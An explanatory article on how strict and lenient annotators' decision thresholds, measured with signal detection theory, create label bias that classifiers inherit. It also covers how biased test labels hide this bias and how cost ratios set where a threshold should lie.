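# Label bias from strict and lenient annotators, and how incentives shift their decision thresholds

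## How a labeler's threshold works

Many automatic classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled. A moderator marks a post as bullying or a pathologist marks a cell as cancerous, and software then looks for patterns that reproduce those decisions. Labelers (also called annotators or raters) often disagree, even when they work from the same instructions. Some of that disagreement comes from differences in skill or care, and some comes from differences in threshold, the amount of evidence a labeler needs before applying the label. A labeler may also need more evidence for one group of people than for another, and a classifier trained on the labels can learn that difference.

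In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected news passages and Reddit posts that mention conditions such as schizophrenia or ADHD, and asked labelers whether each text expressed stigma. In the third round, three people labeled the same 150 texts. Two who had worked on earlier rounds marked 30.0% and 24.7% of the texts as stigma, while the third, a psychology PhD student who had just joined, marked 66.7%.

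All three labelers read the same texts, so the difference between the newcomer and the other two comes from skill or threshold. The newcomer may have been poor at telling stigma from its absence, or may have seen much the same things in the texts but needed less of them before saying yes. The two returning labelers, whom the study calls A1 and A2, agreed with each other on 69% of the texts, about the same as in the previous round, while the newcomer agreed with them on only 54% and 55%. Either explanation would produce these lower rates, although they seem to point to skill.

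### From evidence to a yes or a no

Signal detection theory, a model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, lets an analyst measure a labeler's skill and threshold separately. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) traces the theory's root idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the sensation a stimulus causes varies randomly from one occasion to the next, so an observer can be wrong without guessing. Psychologists developed the yes-or-no version in the 1950s.

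Its use on content labelers is much more recent. In *Fairness On The Ground*, a 2021 paper from Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues applied it to people who judge whether posts break a bullying policy. They also suggested, citing a laboratory experiment on memory, that incentives could move the thresholds of labelers who are too strict or too lenient.

The model treats evidence as a single number. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who scores a child on a behavior checklist and diagnoses ADHD at 10 points or more. A labeler has no written score, only an impression of how bad a post is, but the model treats that impression as a number too, on a scale from weak to strong.

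Posts that actually break the policy vary in how strong an impression they make. Most fall near an average, a few look mild and a few look flagrant, so plotting them gives a bell curve. Harmless posts form another bell curve further to the left. The two overlap, since a joke between friends can look like an attack and a real attack can be politely worded. Nobody can sort the posts in the overlap without error, so the labeler settles on a strength of impression as the threshold (psychologists usually say "criterion") and answers yes to every post above it.

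Every answer then has one of four outcomes. When a post breaks the policy, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss (a false negative). When a post is harmless, a yes is a false alarm (a false positive) and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of policy-breaking posts that the labeler flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless posts that the labeler flags. These two rates also determine the rates of misses and correct rejections. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. To raise H while lowering F, the labeler has to get better at telling the two kinds of post apart.

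Two formulas turn the rates into measures of skill and threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. A labeler who cannot tell the two kinds of item apart has a d' of 0. Criterion location, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral midpoint between the curves. It is negative when the threshold is to the left of the midpoint and positive when it is to the right.

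The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, again in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes roughly 1, and 0.16 becomes roughly −1. The Excel function is NORM.S.INV.

Both formulas follow from the picture. If the mean of the harmless posts is 0, a labeler who flags a share F of them has a threshold at −z(F). This threshold lies z(H) below the mean of the violating posts, so that mean is z(H) − z(F), which is d'. The midpoint between the two means is d'/2, and c is the threshold minus this midpoint, or −z(F) − d'/2.

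### A worked example

Suppose, using numbers from Stanislaw and Todorov, that harmless posts have a mean of 0, violating posts have a mean of 2, and a labeler sets the threshold at 0.5. The labeler then flags 93.32% of the violating posts and 30.85% of the harmless ones. The z function converts 0.9332 to 1.5 and 0.3085 to −0.5, so d' is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0, and c is −0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. This value of c matches the threshold's position, half a standard deviation to the left of the midpoint at 1.

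Now add a colleague who reads posts just as well but puts the threshold at 1.5, equally far from the midpoint on the other side. Give both of them 1,000 posts, half of them violating:

| | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 467 | 346 |
| Misses | 33 | 154 |
| False alarms | 154 | 33 |
| Correct rejections | 346 | 467 |
| Posts flagged | 621 | 379 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |
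| d' | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The two labelers are equally accurate, but their error counts are reversed. One mostly removes harmless posts by mistake, while the other mostly lets bullying through. An auditor who compared only their accuracy scores would miss this difference. If both labelers get the same impression from each post, they will disagree about 242 of the 1,000, and the one with the lower threshold will say yes every time they disagree.

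But the two labelers tie in accuracy only because the posts are evenly mixed. If only one post in ten broke the policy, the labeler with the low threshold would get about 72% right and the colleague about 91%, though neither's skill would have changed. Wixted makes a related point with two imaginary people taking a memory test. One scores 84% correct and the other 74%, but both have a d' of about 2, and the lower scorer says yes more readily. Percent correct and percent agreement therefore both depend on threshold as well as skill.

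### Skill or threshold in the stigma study

The same arithmetic works on the stigma labels if one annotator's labels, here A1's, stand in for the truth. A1 marked 45 of the 150 texts as stigma, and the agreement rates that Baes and colleagues published are enough to reconstruct how the other two annotators compare. The newcomer flagged 38 of A1's 45 stigma texts and 62 of the other 105, which gives a d' of 0.78 and a c of −0.62. A2 flagged 18 of the 45 and 19 of the 105, which gives a d' of 0.66 and a c of +0.58.

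So the newcomer separated the texts A1 marked yes from those A1 marked no about as well as A2 did. With so few texts, each d' has a standard error of around 0.25, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.66 could easily be chance. The gap in c is 1.2, and the standard errors for c are half those for d'. A2 agreed with A1 more often than the newcomer did mainly because A1 and A2 both said no most of the time.

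A1's labels can be wrong, but using A2's labels as the reference supports the same conclusion. The newcomer then has a higher d' than A1 (1.42 against 0.68) and still a far lower threshold (a c of −0.90 against +0.37). Baes and colleagues also write of "threshold differences" among their labelers. The newcomer's threshold may also have been lower than the team's eventual standard, since the newcomer flagged 100 texts in this one round, while the finished set of 470 texts contains only 87 with the stigma label after the team discussed every disagreement.

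One Reddit post in the finished set describes people with borderline personality disorder as having intense emotional swings and lashing out at whoever is closest. The team finally ruled that it was not stigma, but called it a difficult threshold case. A labeler can understand the post and still label it as stigma.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers discovered that it was partly due to differing thresholds. Radiologists then learned to read every image with a low threshold and re-examine the positives with a high one. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold has moved,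 which remedies for failing sensitivity do not correct.

The formulas separate skill from threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal width as particularly suspect. An analyst who suspects a problem cannot test that assumption with yes-or-no answers and needs graded ones, such as ratings of how sure the labeler is.

The other problem, a practical one, is that a labeler who flags all 25 positive items has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to count half an error, which makes the rate 0.98. With so few items, though, d' and c then depend heavily on the correction.

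### Strict, lenient and "conservative"

A strict labeler has a low threshold and applies the label readily, while a lenient labeler has a high threshold and applies it rarely. In the worked example, the strict labeler flagged 621 posts. A negative c means that a labeler is strict.

People who work on content moderation generally talk this way. Bakalar and colleagues describe a higher threshold as more lenient and a lower one as stricter. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of personalized moderation, sorts 100 labelers from "very strict" to "very lenient" on a scale that also gives strict labelers the negative numbers. (The five categories hold between 17 and 24 labelers each, but only because the researchers aimed for about 20 in each, so the counts are no guide to how common very strict labelers are.)

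Psychologists call a low threshold "liberal" and a high one "conservative", because a person with a high threshold is cautious about saying yes. A "conservative" labeler in a psychology paper is therefore lenient and leaves most posts up. A moderation manager who asked for conservative labelers might well want strict ones.

Sources also differ in how they use the symbol c. Some leave out the minus sign in its formula, which reverses its meaning. Wixted's encyclopedia entry does this in its formula and tables, although its text describes a negative c as a readiness to say yes. Bakalar and colleagues instead use c for the cost ratio, which compares the harm of a false positive with that of a false negative.

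Calling a labeler "strict" also assumes that the positive label is the unwelcome one, such as "violating" or "diseased". If the question on the screen is "Is this post acceptable?", the labeler who says yes most readily is the one a moderator would call lenient. Comparing labelers across tasks therefore requires first recording which answer counts as positive.

### What counts as label bias

Label bias is systematic error in labels, meaning error that leans in a consistent direction or follows a particular group, labeler, tool or procedure. A misplaced threshold produces this kind of error. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025), which requires label quality to differ across social groups. That form is the most harmful, and it arises when a labeler is stricter toward one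 group than another, or when strict labelers happen to handle most of one group's posts. A labeler who is equally strict toward everyone still makes systematic errors, but those errors do not by themselves single out any group.

Label noise is random error. A labeler who sometimes hits the wrong key does so regardless of who wrote the post, and with enough labels these slips tend to average out. Collecting more labels does less to correct errors caused by a shared threshold. If five strict labelers get the same impression from a borderline post, all five flag it, and a majority vote keeps the mistake. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, cite earlier research that found models tolerate label noise but are sensitive to even modest amounts of label bias. Their paper is about tracing outlines in images, so the finding may not fully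 apply to yes-or-no labels.

Label bias can also arise without a human labeler's threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, mentions that language models may extract diagnoses inaccurately from radiology reports in different languages.

An unrepresentative sample is a separate problem from label bias, because the labels may all be correct even though some groups hardly appear. Bakalar and colleagues cite IBM's facial gender classifier, which performed poorly on dark-skinned women. IBM trained a new system on more representative data and reportedly cut the error rate for that group almost tenfold. More data from the same labelers would not reduce label bias in this way, since the new labels would have the same errors.

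In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced underrepresentation and label bias independently into seven datasets. They deleted some of a group's members from the training data to make the group underrepresented, and switched some of its positive labels to negative to create label bias. They concluded that label bias was the more serious problem for fairness.

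Labelers can also be asked to label the wrong thing. A health-care algorithm was trained to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients tended to cost less than white patients with the same need, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Many researchers also call this label bias. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term for arrest records that stand in for crime. Bakalar and colleagues don't include the choice of what to label in the term, and their narrower usage is more practical for someone who commissions or audits labels. Even if the cost figures were exactly right, the algorithm would still misjudge need, and changing a labeler's threshold would not fix that.

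## How differences in strictness become a biased classifier

A classifier learns to reproduce its labelers' answers, including the wrong ones, so it can learn their misplaced thresholds in three ways. The labelers may all be too strict or all be too lenient. They may need less evidence against one group than against another. Or each labeler may treat every group alike, but the strict ones happen to receive more of one group's posts. These problems need different remedies, although the last two can produce identical labels.

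### When every labeler is too strict or too lenient

The strict labeler in the earlier worked example, with a threshold of 0.5, flags 93% of violating posts (the hit rate H) and 31% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate F). If every labeler works this way and 20% of posts truly break the policy (the prevalence), 43% of the training labels will be positive.

A formula from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, gives the consequence for the classifier. Take all the posts that look alike to it, and let p be the share of them that truly violate the policy. The share that labelers mark as violating is then

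F + (H − F) × p

A well-trained classifier's score approaches this share instead of p. If H and F are the same for every kind of post, a classifier trained on strict labelers' labels gives a score of 50% to posts that have only a 31% chance of violating the policy. If all the labelers used the lenient threshold of 1.5, a post would need a 69% chance to get the same score.

The scores are wrong, but they still rank the posts correctly. H is larger than F, so a higher p always gives a higher score. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking also stays correct in a more realistic case, where labelers make most of their mistakes on the hardest items. The proof assumes plenty of data, a flexible model and some limits on the errors, including that the labels carry at least some information about every item.

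Collecting more labels from the same people only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share. A small set of correct labels is more useful, because a team can use it to work out where to move the cutoff. With the strict labelers above, a team that wants to remove posts with at least a 50% chance of violating the policy should set its cutoff at a score of 62%.

Random labeling errors can also move a cutoff. If labelers give the wrong answer 10% of the time in both directions, a cutoff of 50% stays correct, but a team that wants to catch posts with at least a 20% chance of violating the policy must set its cutoff at 26%.

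A shared threshold can still hurt one group more than another. If one group's harmless posts seem half a standard deviation rougher than everyone else's, perhaps because its members tease each other more, the strict threshold flags 50% of those posts instead of 31%.

### When labelers hold one group to a different threshold

Now suppose labelers use a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 1.5 for group B. A classifier that can tell the groups apart learns a separate formula for each. A score of 50% then means a 31% chance of a violation if the post comes from group A and a 69% chance if it comes from group B. Posts within each group are still ranked correctly, but the combined ranking is wrong, and no single cutoff can fix it. Having the same labelers label more posts doesn't remove the difference, and majority votes can amplify a bias that the labelers share.

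The best-known case involves African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to build hate-speech detectors. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled AAE, the more often they had labeled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

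Classifiers trained on these labels showed the same pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. Its accuracy was higher on AAE tweets, 94% against 88%, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. On a separate set of tweets from people who had stated their race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

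These figures alone don't prove that the labelers used two thresholds. The smaller collection consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, which may have selected different kinds of tweets from each dialect. Bakalar and colleagues also point out that a classifier tends to make more false positives in a group with more true positives, even when it applies the same standard to everyone. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, and acknowledged that testing this would take a deep understanding of social norms.

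Their experiment is better evidence about the labelers. They asked three separate groups of crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and whether it offended them personally. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly.

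Without the extra information, workers answered "yes" in 42.5% of ratings when asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they were prompted to consider race. Only the race prompt made a statistically significant difference to their answers about whether the tweet offended them personally.

Since the tweets were the same in all three conditions, the difference must come from how people judged them. But the experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show whether workers changed their thresholds or understood the tweets better. Knowing the dialect may help workers recognize a friendly greeting, which changes the evidence rather than the threshold. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues warn that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Laboratory experiments have found thresholds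 that differ by race in other kinds of decisions.

Later work supports the finding about classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019 and found higher rates of predicted abuse for AAE in all five. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six automatic tools on YouTube comments, tweets and two sets of spoken interviews. Speakers who used a lot of AAE received substantially more toxic scores, even when the subject was nearly the same. None of these studies repeated the experiment with dialect information, which remains the weaker part of the case.

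Sabadin and colleagues also cite a 2021 test in which four hate-speech detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly cleared only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs. This suggests that the problem lies more in particular in-group uses of words than in rough language in general. They also warn that raising the threshold for a whole dialect would leave its speakers less protected, since they are targets of abuse too.

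### When strict labelers get more of one group's posts

Suppose 20% of posts in each group violate the policy, and two labelers, each with a d' of 2, treat the groups alike. The strict labeler, with a threshold of 0.5, labels all of group A's posts, and the lenient one, with a threshold of 1.5, labels all of group B's.

| | Group A (strict labeler) | Group B (lenient labeler) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that truly violate the policy | 20% | 20% |
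| Violating posts that get a positive label | 93% | 69% |
| Harmless posts that get a positive label | 31% | 7% |
| All posts that get a positive label | 43% | 19% |
| Positive labels that are correct | 43% | 72% |

The 43% is the sum of 0.20 × 0.93 and 0.80 × 0.31, and the 19% is the same sum with the lenient labeler's rates. Judging by the labels, group A breaks the rules more than twice as often as group B, although the groups behave identically. A smaller gap remains if the strict labeler handles 80% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's, with 39% of group A's posts and 24% of group B's getting a positive label. Splitting both groups' posts evenly between the labelers brings both figures to 31%, which is still too high but is the same for both groups.

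More data from the same source doesn't correct the false difference between the groups, and makes it look more certain. The gap of 24 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points with 1,000 posts per group, and 0.4 points with 100,000.

More labelers can help if they are assigned to each group's posts at random. If half of all labelers are strict and half lenient, and ten randomly chosen labelers split each group's posts equally, the gap is typically around 5 points. With a hundred labelers per group, it is typically below 2. Averaging fails when labelers are assigned systematically, for example when one office handles all the posts in a particular language. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, the mammogram study, suggests a medical equivalent, in which a less experienced radiologist might work at a center that mainly serves one population,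 but it has no data on how often this happens.

In the finished dataset, uneven assignment looks the same as a double standard. Someone who commissions labels can separate the two by recording who labeled each item and having the same people label posts from both groups. If each labeler then flags both groups at the same rate, the original gap came from the assignment. If they still flag one group more, either they hold it to a lower threshold or its posts really differ, and telling which requires expert labels. Random assignment is an easy precaution against the first problem, but it can't remove a double standard.

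### Whether the classifier can recognize the group

A difference in how two groups are labeled carries over to the classifier only if something in the data reveals the group. In the example above, a classifier that couldn't tell group A from group B would learn one blended formula. With groups of equal size, the strict and lenient errors happen to cancel, and a score of 50% means a 50% chance of a violation. If group A supplied 80% of the posts, the same score would mean a 38% chance for everyone. Group B's posts would then be held to too strict a standard, even though their labeler was lenient.

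The mammogram study tested this on about 192,000 images. The task was to classify breast tissue as dense or not dense. To imitate a lenient labeler handling one group of images, the researchers changed the labels from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of that group's patients in the more ambiguous of the two dense categories. In some runs, the groups were images from different scanner manufacturers, which a model could tell apart perfectly. In other runs, the groups were random, so no model could tell them apart.

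Fujifilm scanners produced only 2.7% of the images. When the researchers switched labels in that group, the model's hit rate fell from 92% to 75% on Fujifilm images but barely changed on other manufacturers' images. When they switched labels in a random group, the model's internal representation of dense tissue shifted for all groups alike. Errors stay within the mislabeled group when a model can recognize it, and spread to other groups when it cannot. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) had derived this dependence mathematically in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*.

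Other features often reveal a person's race or sex even after the column that records it is deleted. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the remaining features predicted group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a set of chest X-rays, the images predicted the patient's sex with a score of 0.998. Switching 20% of the women's positive labels to negative increased the gap between men's and women's hit rates from 1 to 9 percentage points, and switching all of them increased it to 48. In an employment dataset where the features predicted ethnicity with a score of only 0.68, switching every positive label in the disadvantaged group increased the gap from 5 to 9 points, partly because the hit rate fell for the other group too.

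For text the group is often impossible to hide, since a dialect consists of the same words that the classifier has to read.

### Why testing on the same labels hides the problem

Teams usually set aside part of their labeled data for testing, so the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. In the example where the strict labeler handled group A and the lenient one handled group B, a classifier that copied both labelers perfectly would score 100% on the test in both groups, but it would flag 31% of group A's harmless posts and 7% of group B's.

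A classifier that was always right would do worse on this test. It would appear to miss 57% of group A's violations and 28% of group B's, because it would not flag the harmless posts that the labelers had marked as violations. An auditor might conclude it was too lenient toward group A and make it stricter toward the group that the labelers had already treated unfairly.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) call this kind of distortion the "biased ruler" effect in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. They studied software that outlines breast tumors on MRI, using scans from 1,506 patients. Each scan had a reference outline that radiologists had drawn or approved, and an automatic outline. The automatic outlines were less accurate for younger patients.

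The researchers trained a model on the expert outlines, with 349 patients in each of three age groups, and scored it by how well its outlines overlapped with the reference, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Against the expert outlines, the model averaged 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for those aged 55 or over, a gap of 0.040. Scoring the same model against the biased automatic outlines exaggerated the gap by 40%, to 0.056.

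Another model, trained on the automatic outlines and scored against the expert ones, had a gap of 0.066, which is 66% wider than the gap for the model trained on expert outlines. Each of these gaps has a standard error of about 0.016, but this somewhat understates the reliability of the comparisons, because they use the same patients.

Label bias doesn't explain the whole disparity. The 0.040 gap appeared with expert labels, and it remained at 0.036 after the researchers gave each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases. Younger patients' tumors were also larger and more varied. A machine made the biased outlines, so the study shows how a model reproduces and worsens uneven labels, but not that human thresholds made the labels uneven.

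Biased reference labels can also make a growing disparity look smaller. In their May 2026 study of image segmentation, Parikh and colleagues used 30,000 pictures of faces with outlines of the facial features. They left the men's outlines alone, shrank a share of the women's, and trained models on the altered set. When they raised the share of altered outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women measured against the altered labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the real gap, measured against the original outlines, rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

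The likely explanation is that a model trained with half of the outlines altered still draws mostly correct ones, and loses points wherever the test outline is wrong. Once most of the training outlines are wrong, the model starts to copy the error, so its test score rises while its real performance falls. A team that tracked only the measured gap would have thought it was making progress. The researchers created this bias on purpose, so the results show that the effect can happen but are weak evidence of its size in ordinary datasets.

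Biased labels do further damage when a team uses them to choose the cutoff. In the mammogram study, the researchers set the cutoff so that the model would flag 10% of the images labeled "not dense". When they had switched labels for Hologic scanners, which supplied 89% of the images, many dense images were labeled "not dense". The model correctly scored these high, but they counted as false positives, so the researchers had to raise the cutoff to get back to 10%. The hit rate on Hologic images fell to 52%, compared with 90% for the same model with a cutoff chosen on correct labels.

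Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied tools that predict reoffending, whose auditors have records of arrests but not of offenses. They found on two real datasets that even small biases in the records could call an audit's conclusions into question. Their method recalculates the audit under different assumptions about the errors in each group. An auditor of human labels could do the same when expert labels are scarce.

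### When training on biased decisions reverses the bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a biased decision-maker's data can produce an algorithm with the opposite bias, although people often assume the bias will be the same. Its main example is a police force that needs less suspicion to search Black pedestrians than white ones. An algorithm then learns from the results of the searches to predict who is carrying contraband.

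Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of pedestrians in each group carry contraband. Half of each group behave nervously and have a 30% chance of carrying it, while the other half behave calmly and have a 10% chance. Officers see this behavior but don't record it. They search white pedestrians only if the chance is at least 20%, which means only the nervous ones, but they search every Black pedestrian. What the algorithm learns then depends on what it has to predict:

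| The algorithm predicts | Training data | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | Searched people only | 20% | 30% |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone | 100% | 50% |
| Whether officers search and find contraband | Everyone | 20% | 15% |

In the top row, the algorithm rates white pedestrians as the greater risk, because officers searched only the most suspicious of them. The more biased the officers are against Black pedestrians, the lower the risk the algorithm assigns to that group. In the other two rows, it inherits the officers' bias. The bottom row counts everyone officers didn't search as carrying nothing, which Rambachan and Roth say is common in some medical applications.

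Reversal requires that the outcome be known only for the people the decision-maker selected, and that the algorithm learn from those people alone. The decision-maker must also apply a different threshold to one group and use relevant information that the algorithm never sees. The recorded outcome must be accurate, which it won't be if officers plant or ignore evidence. If the algorithm can't see race or infer it from other features, the effect can go in either direction.

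Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk program, which include more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They simulated police forces with different degrees of bias by treating some real searches as if they had never happened, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, the algorithm placed fewer of them in the top half of predicted risk. When it instead predicted the decision to search, it placed more of them there. The first result is more favorable to Black pedestrians only in comparison with results from less biased officers' data, and Rambachan and Roth don't claim that the resulting algorithm is fair.

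In ordinary labeling work, the classifier inherits the annotators' bias. A moderator's "violating" label is a decision, like the decision to search, and a classifier trained on it learns to imitate the moderator. The bias can reverse when moderators only choose which posts to send to an expert, and the classifier learns from the expert's verdicts. If the moderators are strict toward group A, they will send the expert many mild posts from that group. The expert will clear most of them, and the classifier will learn that group A's posts are usually harmless. But if the team also adds every unsent post to the training data and labels it "harmless", the classifier will inherit the moderators' bias again.

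## Deciding where the threshold should lie

An auditor needs a standard before calling a labeler too strict, and the neutral midpoint between the two curves does not provide one. Suppose the two labelers from the earlier examples, who read posts equally well but use thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, each label 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 violate the policy. The strict labeler misses 134 violations and flags 2,468 harmless posts, while the lenient one misses 617 violations and flags 534 harmless posts.

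The strict labeler catches 483 more violations but also produces 1,934 more false positives, or about four for each additional violation caught. If missing a violation is more than about four times as bad as flagging a harmless post, the strict labeler does less harm. Otherwise, the lenient one does. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold that does the least harm in this example is about 1.7, so even the lenient labeler is slightly too strict.

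### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The cost ratio, k, is the number of false positives that are as bad as one false negative. Suppose a false positive costs 1 unit, a false negative costs k units and correct answers cost nothing. If a post has a probability p of violating the policy, flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − p. The expected cost of leaving it up is k × p. Flagging is cheaper when

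1 − p < k × p

which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + k)

Bakalar and colleagues apply this rule to a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. Here k is 4, so the doctor should treat any patient with more than a 20% chance of having cancer. They also imagine a spam filter for which hiding a genuine post is ten times as bad as showing spam. That makes k 0.1, so the filter should hide only posts with more than a 91% chance of being spam.

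Courts use different thresholds in criminal and civil cases for the same reason. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John of a crime but find him liable if Bill sues, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, while the two errors in a civil case are about equally bad. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the rule gives a threshold of 91% for the criminal case and 50% for the civil one.

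The formula also works in reverse. The implied threshold is the probability at which a decision-maker actually switches from no to yes, and it reveals the cost ratio behind the decisions:

k = (1 − p)/p

If a doctor starts treating women at a one-in-four chance of cancer and men at a one-in-six chance, the doctor is acting as if a missed cancer were three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment for women and five times as bad for men. The difference may be deliberate, or the doctor may overestimate men's risk. Labelers rarely write down probabilities, so an auditor has to estimate their thresholds from their answers.

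### What to count as a cost

The cost of an error is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same item. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of screening for diabetes. If early treatment brings 50 times as much benefit as the test costs, doctors should screen anyone with at least a 2% chance of having the disease. The cost ratio is 49 rather than 50, because a patient who has diabetes must also take the test to get the benefit. Subtracting the cost of the test matters more when the ratio is small. If treatment were worth only twice the cost of the test, the cost ratio would be 1 and the threshold 50%, but without the subtraction the threshold would be set at 33%.

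The consequences of an error can also vary from item to item. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A moderation team might likewise want a lower threshold for death threats than for insults.

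A team that trains a classifier must also decide where to apply the cost ratio. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying costs only when turning the classifier's probabilities into decisions. Otherwise a team can easily count the costs twice. Suppose k is 4, 20% of posts violate the policy, and labelers with a d' of 2 use the threshold that minimizes expected cost. They flag 84% of violating posts and 16% of harmless ones. If the team then sets the classifier's cutoff at a score of 20%, it will remove posts with as little as a 6% chance of violating the policy, according to the formula from the previous section. That cutoff would be right only if a miss were more than 15 times as bad as a false positive.

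One solution is to have labelers choose whichever answer is more likely and to apply the cost ratio, k, only at the classifier's cutoff. But at Facebook, labelers' decisions both removed posts and trained the classifier. When labels serve both purposes, labelers have to apply k themselves, and the team has to adjust the cutoff to account for that.

### The same threshold for every group

Neither prevalence nor group membership appears in the formula 1/(1 + k). Bakalar and colleagues conclude that if each kind of error is equally bad whichever group it affects, every group should have the same implied threshold. They illustrate this with imaginary cancer patients, again with a k of 4:

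| Chance of cancer | Women (with cancer) | Men (with cancer) | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Don't treat |
| 17% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Don't treat |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

The doctor misses two of the nine cancers in women, a false negative rate of 22%, and three of the seven in men, a rate of 43%. The doctor applies the same rule to both sexes, but a larger share of the men with cancer look like low-risk patients.

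The doctor could nearly equalize the rates by no longer treating the eight women with a 25% chance of cancer, which would raise the women's rate to 44%. This would spare six women unnecessary chemotherapy, preventing six units of harm, but leave two cancers untreated, adding eight. No man would be better off. Treating the 12 men with a 17% chance instead would also do more harm than good, because it would catch two more cancers, preventing eight units of harm, but add ten unnecessary treatments, causing ten.

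The same thing happens with real risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used survey data on about 15,000 American adults and a recommended diabetes screening threshold of 1.5% estimated risk. Among people without diabetes, 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans were above the threshold. Diabetes was more common among Asian Americans overall (11% against 9%), so a larger share of those without it also had a high estimated risk. The researchers prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions that differ between groups, the threshold that minimizes the total harm from errors produces unequal false positive rates.

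The same cutoff score can imply different thresholds for different groups. In one study, leaving race out of the risk model made a nominal threshold of 1.5% work like a threshold of 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

Equal thresholds are right only if a given error is equally harmful to each group. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, a missed case would be worse for them and their threshold should be lower, even though this would widen the gap in false negative rates. Bakalar and colleagues also accept that a court system might treat false positives as worse for a group that suffers harsher consequences from a criminal record.

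### The case for equalizing error rates

A shared threshold can conceal that a decision-maker understands one group badly. Suppose labelers have a d' of 2 for group A's posts but only 1 for group B's, perhaps because they don't know its slang. If k is 4 and 20% of each group's posts violate the policy, the implied threshold that minimizes expected loss is 20% for both. Labelers who use it will miss 16% of group A's violations and flag 16% of its harmless posts. For group B, both figures will be 31%, so its members suffer more errors because of the labelers' ignorance.

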